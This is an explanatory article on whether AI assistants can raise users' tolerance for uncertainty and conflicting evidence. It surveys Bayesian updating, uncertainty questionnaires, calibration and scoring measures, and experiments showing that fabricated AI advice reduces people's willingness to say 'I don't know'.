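# Can AI assistants raise users' tolerance for uncertainty and conflicting evidence?

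## What tolerance for uncertainty means and what would count as raising it

Tolerance for uncertainty is the ability to leave a question open, or to hold a view with partial confidence, for as long as the evidence warrants it. Psychologists and medical educators study it under several overlapping names, including ambiguity tolerance and, for its opposite, intolerance of uncertainty. It is now relevant to AI assistants such as ChatGPT because people ask them questions on which the evidence is thin or experts disagree. An assistant can give a verdict, lay out both sides, state its own doubts, agree with what the person already thinks, or ask questions back. Any of these may change how sure the person is of an answer, but a change in how well they tolerate being unsure is different and harder to detect.

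### Two studies that disagree

Suppose a user with no leaning either way asks an assistant whether a herbal supplement shortens colds. Two studies exist, and one found that it does while the other found that it does not. How sure should the user now be?

Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates evidence to degrees of belief, gives an answer. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

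The likelihood ratio is the probability of a study's result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the first study's result is four times as probable if the supplement works as if it doesn't, so its ratio is 4. The second study's result is three times as probable if the supplement doesn't work, so its ratio is 1/3. The user began at even odds, so the new odds are 1 × 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, which is a probability of 4/7, or about 57%.

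A user who leaves the conversation 90% sure that the supplement works has settled on an answer too early. Ninety per cent means odds of 9 to 1, and even a person who ignored the unfavourable study would only reach 4 to 1, or 80%. Justifying a rise from 57% to 90% would take another study favouring the claim by almost 7 to 1.

A user who concludes that nothing can be known has also made an error, though it is harder to see because 57% is close to a coin toss. The error becomes visible when a third study favours the claim 4 to 1. That should raise the odds to 16 to 3, about 84%, but someone who has dismissed the whole field will not change their estimate. Studies can also disagree and still leave the odds far from even. If a large trial favoured the supplement 8 to 1 and a small one opposed it 2 to 1, the probability of the claim would be 80%, and "the studies disagree" would be a true but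 misleading summary.

The result depends on a person's starting confidence. After the same two studies, someone who started at 20% should end at 25%, and someone who started at 75% should end at 80%, so two people can both handle the evidence well and still differ. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the studies are independent, which fails if, for instance, both relied on the same faulty measure of when a cold ends. No real user will compute 57%, and real studies don't come with likelihood ratios, but the example shows that conflicting evidence justifies a particular range of confidence, and that a person's confidence can be above or below it.

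People can be too sceptical when studies conflict. Koehler and Pennycook (2019), in *How the public, and scientists, perceive advancement of knowledge*, gave participants pairs of studies that either agreed or conflicted and asked whether "we" now know more, less or the same. In one experiment with 873 Americans, the first study found a 20% effect and the second found a 21% effect in either the same or the opposite direction. Participants read that an independent reviewer had judged both studies well executed. On a scale from 1 ("we know less") to 3 ("we know more"), the average was 2.58 for agreeing studies and 2.38 for conflicting ones. "We know less" is much harder to defend than "we know the same", which is a reasonable answer to a perfectly balanced pair because likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4, for example, cancel out. Among scientists in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences who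 were given similar scenarios, conflict mostly moved answers from "more" to "the same", and a smaller share of them than of the public chose "less".

People react to conflicting evidence partly by trusting its sources less. In *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025), some participants read two bloggers who both put the chance of a good outcome between 30% and 70%, while others read one blogger who said 30% and another who said 70%. Although the range was the same, readers of the conflicting pair rated the sources as less credible and showed weaker preferences for the option on offer. When the researchers neutralised the loss of credibility in a later experiment, the effect on preferences shrank. In Bayesian terms, a reader who stops trusting both sources moves both likelihood ratios towards 1 and returns towards their prior. Some of that is reasonable, because at least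 one of two contradictory precise estimates must be wrong, but discarding both goes too far.

Some questions feel unsettled for other reasons. *Conflicting health information* (2015) distinguishes claims that contradict each other from claims that only support different decisions. "Coffee is bad for your heart" and "coffee prevents type 2 diabetes" can both be true, so a person torn between them faces a hard choice even though the evidence doesn't conflict. A question can also feel unsettled because of its wording. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, discuss terms with several legitimate readings, such as "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. If the user had asked whether the supplement was harmful, part of the uncertainty would have come from that word, and a third study would not have removed it.

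### Feeling, disposition and performance

"Tolerance for uncertainty" can refer to a feeling (how distressing a person finds it not to know), a disposition (how willing they are to weigh evidence against their own view) or a performance (how well their confidence fits the evidence). An assistant could improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

Clinical research has concentrated on how uncertainty feels. Nicholas Carleton, a psychologist who developed one of the most widely used questionnaires on the subject, defines tolerance as the capacity to "endure the aversive response" that missing information triggers (quoted in Han and Hofmann, 2025, *Uncertainty tolerance in healthcare*). Clinical researchers treat intolerance of uncertainty as a trait of people who find uncertain situations distressing and hard to accept, and therapists who treat anxiety disorders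 try to reduce it. On that definition, the person with the fewest and mildest negative reactions is the most tolerant.

Han and Hofmann think this is a poor ideal, and their reasons also apply to AI assistants. Fear can protect a patient by leading them to refuse a risky treatment, while optimism can expose a patient to its harms. Uncertainty can also be welcome. A patient with advanced cancer may take heart from an untested drug because nobody knows that it will fail. A broader definition, also given in *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect*, therefore covers positive and negative responses to being aware of one's own ignorance, including thoughts and actions as well as emotions. For the user with the cold, a confident answer is the quickest relief from not knowing. If the assistant says that the supplement works, the user may feel calm and be 90% sure, but the calm comes from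 removing the uncertainty, so the user gets no practice in tolerating it.

Psychologists distinguish cognitive capacity, roughly what intelligence tests measure, from thinking dispositions, and *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* treats both as contributors to rational judgment. Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and give it fair weight. Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, argues that it makes confidence judgments more accurate and reduces overconfidence where extreme confidence is not warranted. This is a reason to expect people with the disposition to weigh evidence well, but the disposition does not guarantee that they will. A user may willingly read a study that contradicts their view and then give a survey of thirty people the same weight as a trial of three thousand.

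The Bayesian example describes performance, usually called calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Calibration can only be measured over many judgments. About 57% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 57% confidence should prove true. Part of performing well is knowing when not to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) call the capacity to suspend judgment a precondition for calibrated reasoning. In their experiments, access to faulty AI advice made people more confident and less often correct.

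Han and Hofmann would object to using any result to test tolerance. They argue that people facing uncertainty cannot know in advance how things will turn out, so a standard that depends on outcomes comes too late to guide them. They prefer to define tolerance as a capacity to adapt, which rests on humility, flexibility and courage. Their objection is strong against judging a patient's choice by whether the treatment worked, but weaker against judging confidence by the evidence available at the time. For example, 57 per cent was the right level of confidence in the supplement even if a later trial shows it to be useless.

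Their emphasis on action does, however, correct the possible misreading that holding a question open means doing nothing. At 57%, a cheap and harmless supplement may be worth trying, while a drug with serious side effects probably is not. The user can make either choice and still be ready to revise the belief.

### Changes that resemble greater tolerance

Lower confidence is the easiest change to mistake for a gain in tolerance for uncertainty. In the supplement case, a user who read the favourable study first should rise to 80% and then fall to 57%, while a user who read the unfavourable one first should fall to 25% and then rise to 57%. Both handled the evidence correctly, though the second study lowered one user's confidence and raised the other's. An assistant that made every user less sure of everything would help overconfident users on disputed questions but harm everyone on settled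 ones, for example by lowering their confidence that smoking causes lung cancer from 99% to 70%. A real gain would increase doubt only where the evidence is weak.

A more moderate opinion is also ambiguous evidence, because how extreme a view is differs from how firmly a person holds it. One person may be completely certain that the supplement has a small effect, while another suspects a large effect but gives it only a 40% chance. The first person is less open-minded despite having the more moderate opinion. Moderation can also come from politeness, fatigue, or a rule of thumb that the truth lies in the middle, none of which involves the evidence.

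Correcting a false belief does not by itself show that a user has become more tolerant of uncertainty. A user who goes from 90% sure of a false claim to 10% sure is better informed, and experiments on debunking dialogues, in which an AI presents evidence against such claims, show that shifts in this direction occur. But the user may only have replaced one certainty with another on the assistant's word. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, therefore distinguishes the correction of a particular claim from what a person can later do with a new one. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to give the user a different claim and see whether their confidence followed the evidence there too.

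### Three levels of gain

An improvement can exist at three levels, each more demanding than the last. The lowest is better judgment while the assistant is present. The user weighs both studies and settles near 57%, which is worth having, but the user may only have copied a number. The middle level is better judgment on a test taken without the assistant. Given two new studies on, say, a remedy for back pain, the user again reaches a level of confidence that fits the evidence. The highest level is lasting change that transfers to new topics. Weeks later, the same person reads conflicting reports on a method of teaching children to read and weighs them without accepting the first outright or dismissing both.

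Trattner's definition of transfer explains why the highest level needs so many conditions. The person must work without the assistant or an equivalent, or the test will measure the assistant. The claims must be new, because the test may otherwise measure memory. Some time must also pass, because an effect seen five minutes later may only mean that the conversation is still fresh in the person's mind. Trattner suggests waiting, for example, 7 to 14 days, but warns that even this cannot establish an effect lasting months. It also matters how much the new claims differ from the original ones. A second claim about cold remedies that rests on the same sort of trial is a near test, while a claim from another field that calls for the same strategy is a far one.

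*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction between performance and learning, which is older than AI, from research on learning. Performance is what people do during a task, often with support, and learning is what they retain and can apply to new tasks without help. A student who crams may do well in the next morning's test and remember little a month later.

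Experiments on AI assistance show that success at the lowest level does not predict success at the other levels. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI, but then did worse and gave up more often without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that assistance helped people considerably while they played a game but gave them no reliable advantage afterwards. Among the 97 participants in one analysis, those who did better with assistance tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31), perhaps because the people who relied most on the advice gained the most from it at the time.

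The pattern is not universal. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI. Those with access scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Together, these studies show that gains measured while people are using AI may not last. But they concern knowledge and skill at tasks with right answers, so they do not show whether people become better at holding a view they are unsure of.

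Most research stops at the lowest level. Trattner says this of work on AI-assisted fact-checking, and Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, say the same of human–AI interaction research generally, where evaluation "commonly ends with the assisted episode". They add that a person's competence, reliance on the AI and awareness of their own accuracy can change in different directions, so a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. In education, it is often unclear which level a study measured. Cardoso-Silva (2026), in *The Wrong Test*, relays a count from a meta-analysis of ChatGPT experiments. Of the 51 studies used to estimate academic performance, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether students could use it, and only nine clearly prohibited it.

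Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Concept Clarity and AI Anxiety in Graduate Students*, measured intolerance of uncertainty in 2,176 graduate students, but as a trait that might alter the links between other characteristics and anxiety about AI. A single survey of that kind cannot show whether using an assistant changes the trait. Gur-Arieh and colleagues come closer to the question when they list "diminished tolerance for ambiguity" among the risks of letting language models settle the meaning of contested terms. They argue by analogy with satellite navigation, whose heavy users form weaker spatial memories when they navigate without it. The skill of grappling with ambiguity might weaken through disuse in the same way. They call this plausible but do not measure it.

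## How tolerance for uncertainty is measured

Researchers measure tolerance for uncertainty with self-report questionnaires or scored tasks. Questionnaires are quick and mostly cover feelings and dispositions. Tasks measure performance, but many of them only work if the researcher knows how confident a person should be.

### Questionnaires

Psychologists usually report two figures for a questionnaire's reliability. Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1, shows how consistently people answer the different items, and 0.7 is a common minimum. A retest correlation shows whether people rank in roughly the same order when they answer again later. Both figures can be high even if the questionnaire measures something other than what it was designed to measure. The reliable change index uses reliability figures like these to judge whether one person's score has changed by more than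 measurement noise.

The short Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale, or IUS-12, is a standard clinical measure. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all characteristic of me") to 5 ("entirely characteristic of me"). Seven concern anxiety about the future, such as "Unforeseen events upset me greatly", and five concern being unable to act, such as "When it's time to act, uncertainty paralyses me". Internal consistency (alpha) was 0.89 among the graduate students Li and colleagues surveyed. Scores correlate at 0.96 with those on the 27-item original, according to *Academic stress and employment anxiety among graduating students*. Scores are also stable over time. *Measuring Intolerance of Uncertainty After Acquired Brain Injury* cites a retest correlation of 0.77 over two weeks in people without such injuries, and an agreement coefficient of 0.87 over twelve weeks.

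Researchers have disagreed about how many separate things the scale measures. *Seeking certainty about Intolerance of Uncertainty* reports that analyses of the 27-item version have found one to five factors, depending partly on the sample and the language. In *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention*, Yu (2026) gave the 12-item version to 504 first-year students in China. One general factor accounted for about 75% of the variance that the items shared, and the two subscales added little reliable information beyond it, so the total score is safer to use than the subscale scores.

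The larger problem for research on AI assistants is that the items concern surprises, plans and decisions in everyday life, and none concerns how a person weighs evidence. A user who is wrongly 90% sure that a supplement works may still score as highly tolerant of uncertainty because unforeseen events don't bother them.

Tolerance-of-ambiguity scales come closer to measuring tolerance for intellectual uncertainty. Stanley Budner's 16-item scale from 1962 includes the statement that an expert without "a definite answer" probably doesn't know much. Disagreeing counts as tolerance, and that attitude would help a user when an assistant declines to give a verdict. But the scale covers new, complex and insoluble situations, and a person may enjoy novelty while hating unsolvable problems. Its internal consistency is therefore poor, with an alpha of about 0.5 in Budner's own samples.

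Need for closure is the desire for a firm answer, whatever the answer is. Donna Webster and Arie Kruglanski published a 42-item scale for it in 1994, with items such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" and an alpha of 0.84. The concept is relevant here because a confident assistant plausibly satisfies that desire. However, the total score also includes a liking for order and routine, and the original decisiveness items reflect how easily people make decisions more than how much they want to have made them. An assistant could teach someone to leave medical questions open without changing the part of their score that reflects a liking for order.

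*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, by Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak, recommends a 13-item scale for measuring actively open-minded thinking. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6, with no neutral point. Disagreeing with "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" raises the score. Stanovich and Toplak estimate the scale's internal consistency (alpha) at 0.84, based on the 12 items they already had data on together.

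Their recommended version corrects a flaw that took them years to notice. Earlier scales included general statements about revising one's "beliefs", and respondents had to decide which beliefs to think of. A secular person might think of a preference between two supermarkets, whereas a religious person might think of God. In one study, replacing "belief" with "opinion" weakened the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief from −0.42 to −0.20. A trial of an AI assistant could run into a similar problem. A respondent might think of something trivial when first rating a statement, then think of vaccines when rating it again after an hour's conversation about them.

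One item in the scale's older versions, "There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues", matches tolerance for uncertainty almost exactly. But in *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, a survey of Americans and Swiss about genome-edited food, answers to this item did not correlate with the rest of the scale among the Swiss. Alpha was also low, at 0.70 in the United States and 0.62 in Switzerland. A respondent may approve of being undecided because they weigh evidence carefully or because they don't care about the issues, and the item does not distinguish between these reasons.

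General intellectual humility is the recognition, across topics, that one's beliefs may be wrong and can be revised. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) measured it with six items rated from 1 to 7, including "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" and "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence". The scale's alpha ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Among participants who chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject, scores before and after the chat correlated at 0.90, but these participants answered the same six questions twice in one session and may have remembered their earlier answers.

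All six statements describe something admirable, and agreeing with all of them gives the highest score. Mahjabin and Baten cite evidence that social desirability does not unduly distort such scales. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) are more sceptical in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asking who would wish to report being arrogant or closed-minded. The two views are partly compatible. People may describe themselves fairly honestly in an ordinary survey, but after an assistant has spent ten minutes explaining the value of humility, they know which answer the researcher hopes for. Their standards may also have changed, so a person who has just learned how much open-mindedness demands could rate themselves lower than before, even though they have improved.

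### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

The scale for actively open-minded thinking has the best record. Stanovich and his colleagues compared scores on a 30-item version of their scale with performance on 20 tests of reasoning skills, including probabilistic reasoning and avoiding overconfidence. The scores correlated with performance on all 20 tests, and for 17 of them improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone. This is impressive for a questionnaire, because the tests have right answers and people cannot do well on them by claiming to be open-minded.

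However, the same scale fails to predict myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments by whether they favour one's own side. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox, since the disposition the scale measures is almost defined as avoiding that bias. In several studies, people generated more arguments for their own position than against it, and high scorers did so about as much as low scorers. In one study of opinions on climate change, liberals and conservatives with high scores were further apart than those with low scores, although a later study did not find this. For disputed questions, this failure matters more than what the scale does predict, because users who ask an assistant about them often have a side already.

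Evidence on intellectual humility is mixed. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* reports that Mark Leary and colleagues, who developed the six-item scale, found that people with high scores were better at telling strong persuasive arguments from weak ones. But self-rated humility had no detectable connection with how humbly people argued in a study of live discussion. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023) had 303 people complete a 22-item humility questionnaire, then recorded them debating university tuition fees in small groups. Linguists coded how humbly each person argued, and the correlations between these scores and the four parts of the questionnaire ranged from −0.07 to 0.05.

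*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), a study of learning with AI, even reports an exploratory result opposite to what would be expected. Among people who used a chatbot to research a debated topic, those with low humility scores afterwards produced more new arguments and better-reasoned explanations than those with high scores. The paper presents this as a curiosity for others to investigate. Participants completed the humility questionnaire after the task, so the task could also have affected their answers.

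Most of the evidence on intolerance of uncertainty links one questionnaire to another. For example, Yu's students who were less tolerant of uncertainty worried more about the reliability of AI output (a standardised coefficient of 0.31), but they reported both in the same survey. Paul, Pedersen and Fuławka (2025) tested behaviour directly in *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty*. They asked 100 people in Germany to make 120 choices between hypothetical painkillers that differed in how often they worked and in their side effects. Participants read the probabilities for half the choices, and had to discover them for the other half by clicking on each drug as many times as they liked to see what happened.

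Participants who scored as more intolerant of uncertainty on the questionnaire did not measurably give more weight to side effects, exaggerate small risks or gather more information. They should have done at least one of these if the questionnaire captured how people act under uncertainty. The correlations between questionnaire scores and the main behavioural measures ranged from −0.02 to 0.08, and the data were about seven to eight times as probable if there was no correlation as if there was one. The imaginary pain may not have frightened participants, or the general sample may have contained few people with severe intolerance. Earlier studies using the beads task, in which people draw beads from a container until they feel able to judge its mix of colours, have given inconsistent results.

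*Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes* found that people who reported greater intolerance of uncertainty chose a lottery with unknown odds more often (correlations of about 0.3), the reverse of what one would expect. With about 50 participants, this may be chance, and a model-based estimate of their attitude to ambiguity showed no such relationship. But together with the painkiller experiment, the result gives little reason to treat a lower score on the clinical scale as evidence that someone handles uncertain information better.

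### Scoring stated probabilities

A more direct approach is to ask people how probable a claim is and compare their answers with the truth. The Brier score does this for a single answer:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false, so 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst. In the supplement example, the right probability after two conflicting studies was 4/7, or about 57%. A user who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the supplement works and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. The expected score weights these by their probabilities:

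4/7 × 0.01 + 3/7 × 0.81 ≈ 0.35

The same calculation for a user who says 57% gives about 0.24. No other answer has a lower expected score, which is why researchers call the Brier score a proper scoring rule: people do best by reporting the probability that the evidence supports. The general formula shows why. If the right probability is q and the person states p, then

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

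The first term is the uncertainty in the question itself, which nobody can remove. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, which is 0.11 for the user who says 90% and zero for the user who says 57%.

A single question is a poor test of judgment because an overconfident answer often scores better. The supplement has a 57% chance of working, and if it does, the user who said 90% gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.18 for the user who said 57%. Over many independent questions of this kind, the user who says 57% scores better, but it takes about 36 questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. By the same standard, distinguishing that user from one who always says 50% would take about 770. A researcher who has built the evidence knows q, and can avoid most of this noise by scoring (p − q)² directly.

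That option is especially useful for disputed questions, because the Brier score can't be calculated without an outcome and these questions don't have one yet. Researchers can instead use forecasts that will soon resolve, old questions with answers that participants don't know, or invented cases with known probabilities. All of these differ somewhat from what people ask an assistant about.

A calibration curve shows whether someone is overconfident or underconfident. The researcher groups a person's answers by stated confidence and plots the percentage of claims in each group that were true. Suppose a user assigns 60% confidence to sixty claims, of which 36 are true, and 90% to forty claims, of which 28 are true. The point for the 60% group lies on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. The point for the 90% group lies 20 percentage points below it, because only 70% of those claims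 were true. This user is overconfident only when nearly certain, which an average Brier score would not show. The curve needs a lot of data. If a person's underlying accuracy in a group is 57%, the plotted point has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten claims and still 5 with a hundred.

A user can also be well calibrated without being able to tell true claims from false ones. If half of a hundred claims are true, a user who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated. So is a user who answers 80% to fifty claims, of which 40 are true, and 20% to the other fifty, of which 10 are true. But the second user's Brier score is 0.16 and the first's is 0.25, where lower is better. An assistant that taught people to answer 50% to everything would make them perfectly calibrated on this test, so researchers should report calibration and Brier scores together.

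### Measuring how far people update

Calibration concerns where a person ends up. The updating coefficient concerns how they respond to a piece of evidence:

updating coefficient = observed change in belief ÷ change that Bayes' rule prescribes

A response is correct if the coefficient is 1, too small if it is between 0 and 1, and too large if it is above 1. A negative coefficient means that the person changed their belief in the wrong direction. For example, if a user is 80% sure after the favourable supplement study and then reads the unfavourable one, Bayes' rule prescribes a fall of 23 percentage points, to 57%. If the user falls only to 70%, the coefficient is 10/23, or about 0.44. If they fall to 40%, it is about 1.75, and if they become 85% sure, it is about −0.22.

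Researchers can use the coefficient to detect a user who has given up on a subject. Such a user does not change their view when a third study favours the supplement, so their coefficient is zero.

Researchers need to ask for a probability after each study. If one study favours a claim 4 to 1 and another opposes it 4 to 1, the correct overall change is zero, and the coefficient is undefined because it is divided by that change. A person who weighed both studies correctly would also give the same final answer as a person who ignored both. Some researchers would prefer to calculate the coefficient from the logarithm of the odds, because on that scale a given study has the same effect whatever the starting point. The fall from 80% to 70% then has a coefficient of 0.49 instead of 0.44. However, answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which people often give, have infinite log odds.

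The denominator is easy to calculate in an artificial task. For example, if one jar contains 60% black beads and another contains 40%, drawing a black bead favours the first jar by 1.5 to 1. For real controversies, nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a study, let alone of a whole conversation, so researchers usually report only the numerator, the observed change.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked believers in conspiracy theories to rate a statement of their belief from 0 ("Definitely false") to 100 ("Definitely true"), before and after talking to an AI. The midpoint was labelled "Uncertain". A fall from 90 to 50 and a fall from 90 to 10 both count as reductions in belief, but the first person has become unsure and the second has become nearly certain that the statement is false. Someone who chooses 50 may mean that the evidence is balanced or that they have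 no idea. The researchers also analysed only people who began at 50 or higher, and people selected for high ratings tend to give lower ones the second time even without an intervention. One of their two experiments included a control group, which talked to an AI about something else, to rule this out.

### Measuring when people decline to answer

Simply counting how often people say "I don't know" is a poor measure of tolerance because it rewards those who never commit themselves. The selective withholding index corrects for this:

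selective withholding = withholding rate on unanswerable questions − withholding rate on answerable ones

Suppose a test contains 20 questions that the available evidence can settle and 20 that it cannot. The table gives invented results for four users.

| User | "I don't know" on 20 unanswerable questions | "I don't know" on 20 answerable questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |
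| Always says "I don't know" | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 0 |
| Withholds mainly where the evidence is lacking | 16 (80%) | 3 (15%) | 0.65 |
| Withholds mainly where the evidence is good | 4 (20%) | 9 (45%) | −0.25 |

The user who always says "I don't know" scores zero (100% minus 100%), as does the user who never says it. Neither distinguishes between open and settled questions. The third user does, and the fourth has the distinction backwards, perhaps because they have strong opinions on open questions and know little about settled ones.

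As the fourth case suggests, the index mixes general knowledge with judgment about evidence. A person who has never learned the boiling point of ethanol is right to say "I don't know", but this lowers their score because the question has an answer. Researchers can reduce the problem by supplying the evidence needed to answer each answerable question, and relevant evidence with the others too. They should also report the two rates separately, since a user with rates of 90% and 30% has the same index as one with 60% and 0% but is much more cautious. With only 20 questions of each kind, the third user's 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the index is better for comparing groups than for judging individuals.

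It also forces every question into one of two categories. The supplement question, at 57%, falls between settled and unanswerable, so a user could reasonably answer "probably" or decline. Stated probabilities handle such cases better, but withholding an answer is more natural for people who would never put a number on a belief.

### Coding what people write and say

Researchers can also have people write about a disputed topic and then code the reasoning in their answers. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues did this with 194 people who researched questions such as whether bottled water should be banned. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research, then explained their own position in two to five sentences. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored each explanation from 0 to 4, with up to two points for coherence and up to two for the perspectives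 it mentioned.

The researchers counted only arguments that a participant had not given the first time. They had planned to subtract the number of arguments before from the number after, but most participants did not repeat what they had already written. Someone who listed four arguments at first and three new ones later would have scored minus one despite having learned three things. An AI model did most of the coding, using rules and examples from the human coders. When one of the researchers recoded 20 responses by hand, agreement was high for the count (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and perfect for the two parts of the reasoning score.

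Written answers depend on effort, even when coders agree on how to score them. A person who has understood six new arguments but wants to finish the survey may write down only two. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues acknowledge that a written measure reflects people's motivation and willingness to explain their thinking as well as their access to information. In their data, people with strong prior attitudes gave less well-reasoned explanations, and it is hard to tell whether they considered fewer perspectives or just saw less need to explain themselves. Giving everyone the same writing time and recording the length of each response would help. Even then, a longer list of arguments shows that the writer knows the debate, but not that their confidence fits the strength of the arguments.

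Brand and colleagues designed a written test that is harder to fake. In their Ideological Turing Test, people write reasons that someone on the other side of a dispute might give, and people on that side rate how much they agree with each reason without knowing who wrote it. An imitation passes if its rating is at least the rounded average for reasons written by people on that side. Six hundred people wrote reasons about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit, and another 1,200 rated them. About 71% of the imitations passed on veganism, 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines.

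The comparison with genuine supporters was essential because non-vegans were lukewarm about all arguments, including their own side's. When the researchers instead required raters to "agree" or "strongly agree", 71% of non-vegans' imitations passed but only 32% of vegans' did, even though the vegans were no worse at the task. Writers who passed were less likely to consider their opponents ignorant or immoral. But the test measures understanding of other people's reasons, and a person can imitate an opponent perfectly while remaining certain that the opponent is wrong.

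How people speak also provides evidence, but it takes more work to measure. Hanel and colleagues coded interruptions, hedges such as "I think", nods, tone of voice and many other signs, and combined them because no single sign is reliable. For example, someone who rarely speaks may seem humble, but not if they ignore what others say and make their few remarks with absolute conviction. The researchers also distinguished humility from servility, which is accepting whatever others say. A measure that counted every concession to an AI assistant as open-mindedness would miss that distinction.

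### Which measures suit which level of gain

The Brier score, the updating coefficient and the selective withholding index can measure judgment while the assistant is present, because they apply to answers people give during or straight after a conversation. But a user who copies "57%" from the screen also gets a perfect updating coefficient. Coded writing is least informative at this level, because users can paste in arguments they have not understood.

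An unaided test can use the same three scores. The new claims need to be as difficult as the earlier ones, or a difference in difficulty will look like a change in the person. Written arguments are more useful here because people must produce them from memory, though arguments on the original topic mainly show what a person has learned about it. Questionnaires are less suitable because self-descriptions are only weakly linked to behaviour, so a higher humility score straight after a conversation shows only that people describe themselves differently.

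Measuring lasting transfer again requires the performance measures. The updating coefficient is well suited to this because, if the researcher supplies the evidence, it does not depend on how much a person already knows about a new subject. A calibration curve is practical only for whole groups because it needs so many answers. Questionnaires on general dispositions are most useful at this level, as a supplement to the performance measures. Scores on the IUS-12 normally change little over twelve weeks, so a sustained difference between a treated group and a control group would be meaningful. If the treated group also updated more accurately on unfamiliar evidence, researchers could reasonably say that both people's feelings about uncertainty and their skill in handling evidence had changed.

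## How an available AI answer affects the decision to say "I don't know"

A person who says "I don't know" often has an answer in mind but decides not to give it. The decision depends on how likely they think the answer is to be right and how bad a mistake would be. Assistants offer an answer to almost any question, so they may lead people to say "I don't know" less often, even when that would be the better choice.

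### The threshold account

In 1996 the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith argued that people volunteer an answer when their confidence in it passes a threshold, and that they raise the threshold when errors have worse consequences. Marcoccia and colleagues draw on this account in their experiments on AI advice.

The best criterion follows from the payoffs. Suppose a correct answer gains an amount G, a wrong one loses an amount L, and saying "I don't know" costs nothing. A person whose answer has probability p of being right should give it if

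p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L ÷ (G + L)

If the gain from a correct answer equals the loss from a mistake, the criterion is 50%. If the loss is three times the gain, the criterion is 75%. If there is no loss, the criterion is zero and even a wild guess is worth making.

An assistant could reduce withholding by raising confidence or by lowering the criterion. Someone who is 40% sure of an answer and has a criterion of 50% will say "I don't know". If an assistant gives the same answer, their confidence might rise to 75%. Or it might stay at 40% while their criterion drops to 30%, perhaps because repeating somebody else's answer feels less risky. They would answer in both cases, but they would still feel unsure only in the second. Higher confidence is justified if the assistant is usually right, whereas a lower criterion helps only people who were too cautious before.

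### Five experiments with wrong advice

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments (1a, 1b, 2, 3 and 4) with 3,132 participants. They asked everyone the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent an answer. For example, it said on different occasions that Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams* was a monkey, a falcon and a dove, when it is actually a cat.

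The researchers wanted the model to give wrong answers because, if it had usually been right, a fall in "I don't know" responses might only have shown that people were sensibly following good advice.

In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions either alone or with the option of asking the model about each one. Those working alone withheld an answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with access to AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed anyone who asked for advice one of three wrong or mostly wrong responses that the model had produced earlier. Participants withheld an answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it.

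Two of the researchers classified the answers by hand. They counted blanks, admissions of ignorance and random typing as withholding, but a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer. The measure therefore can't distinguish a person who is now sure from one who is only willing to guess.

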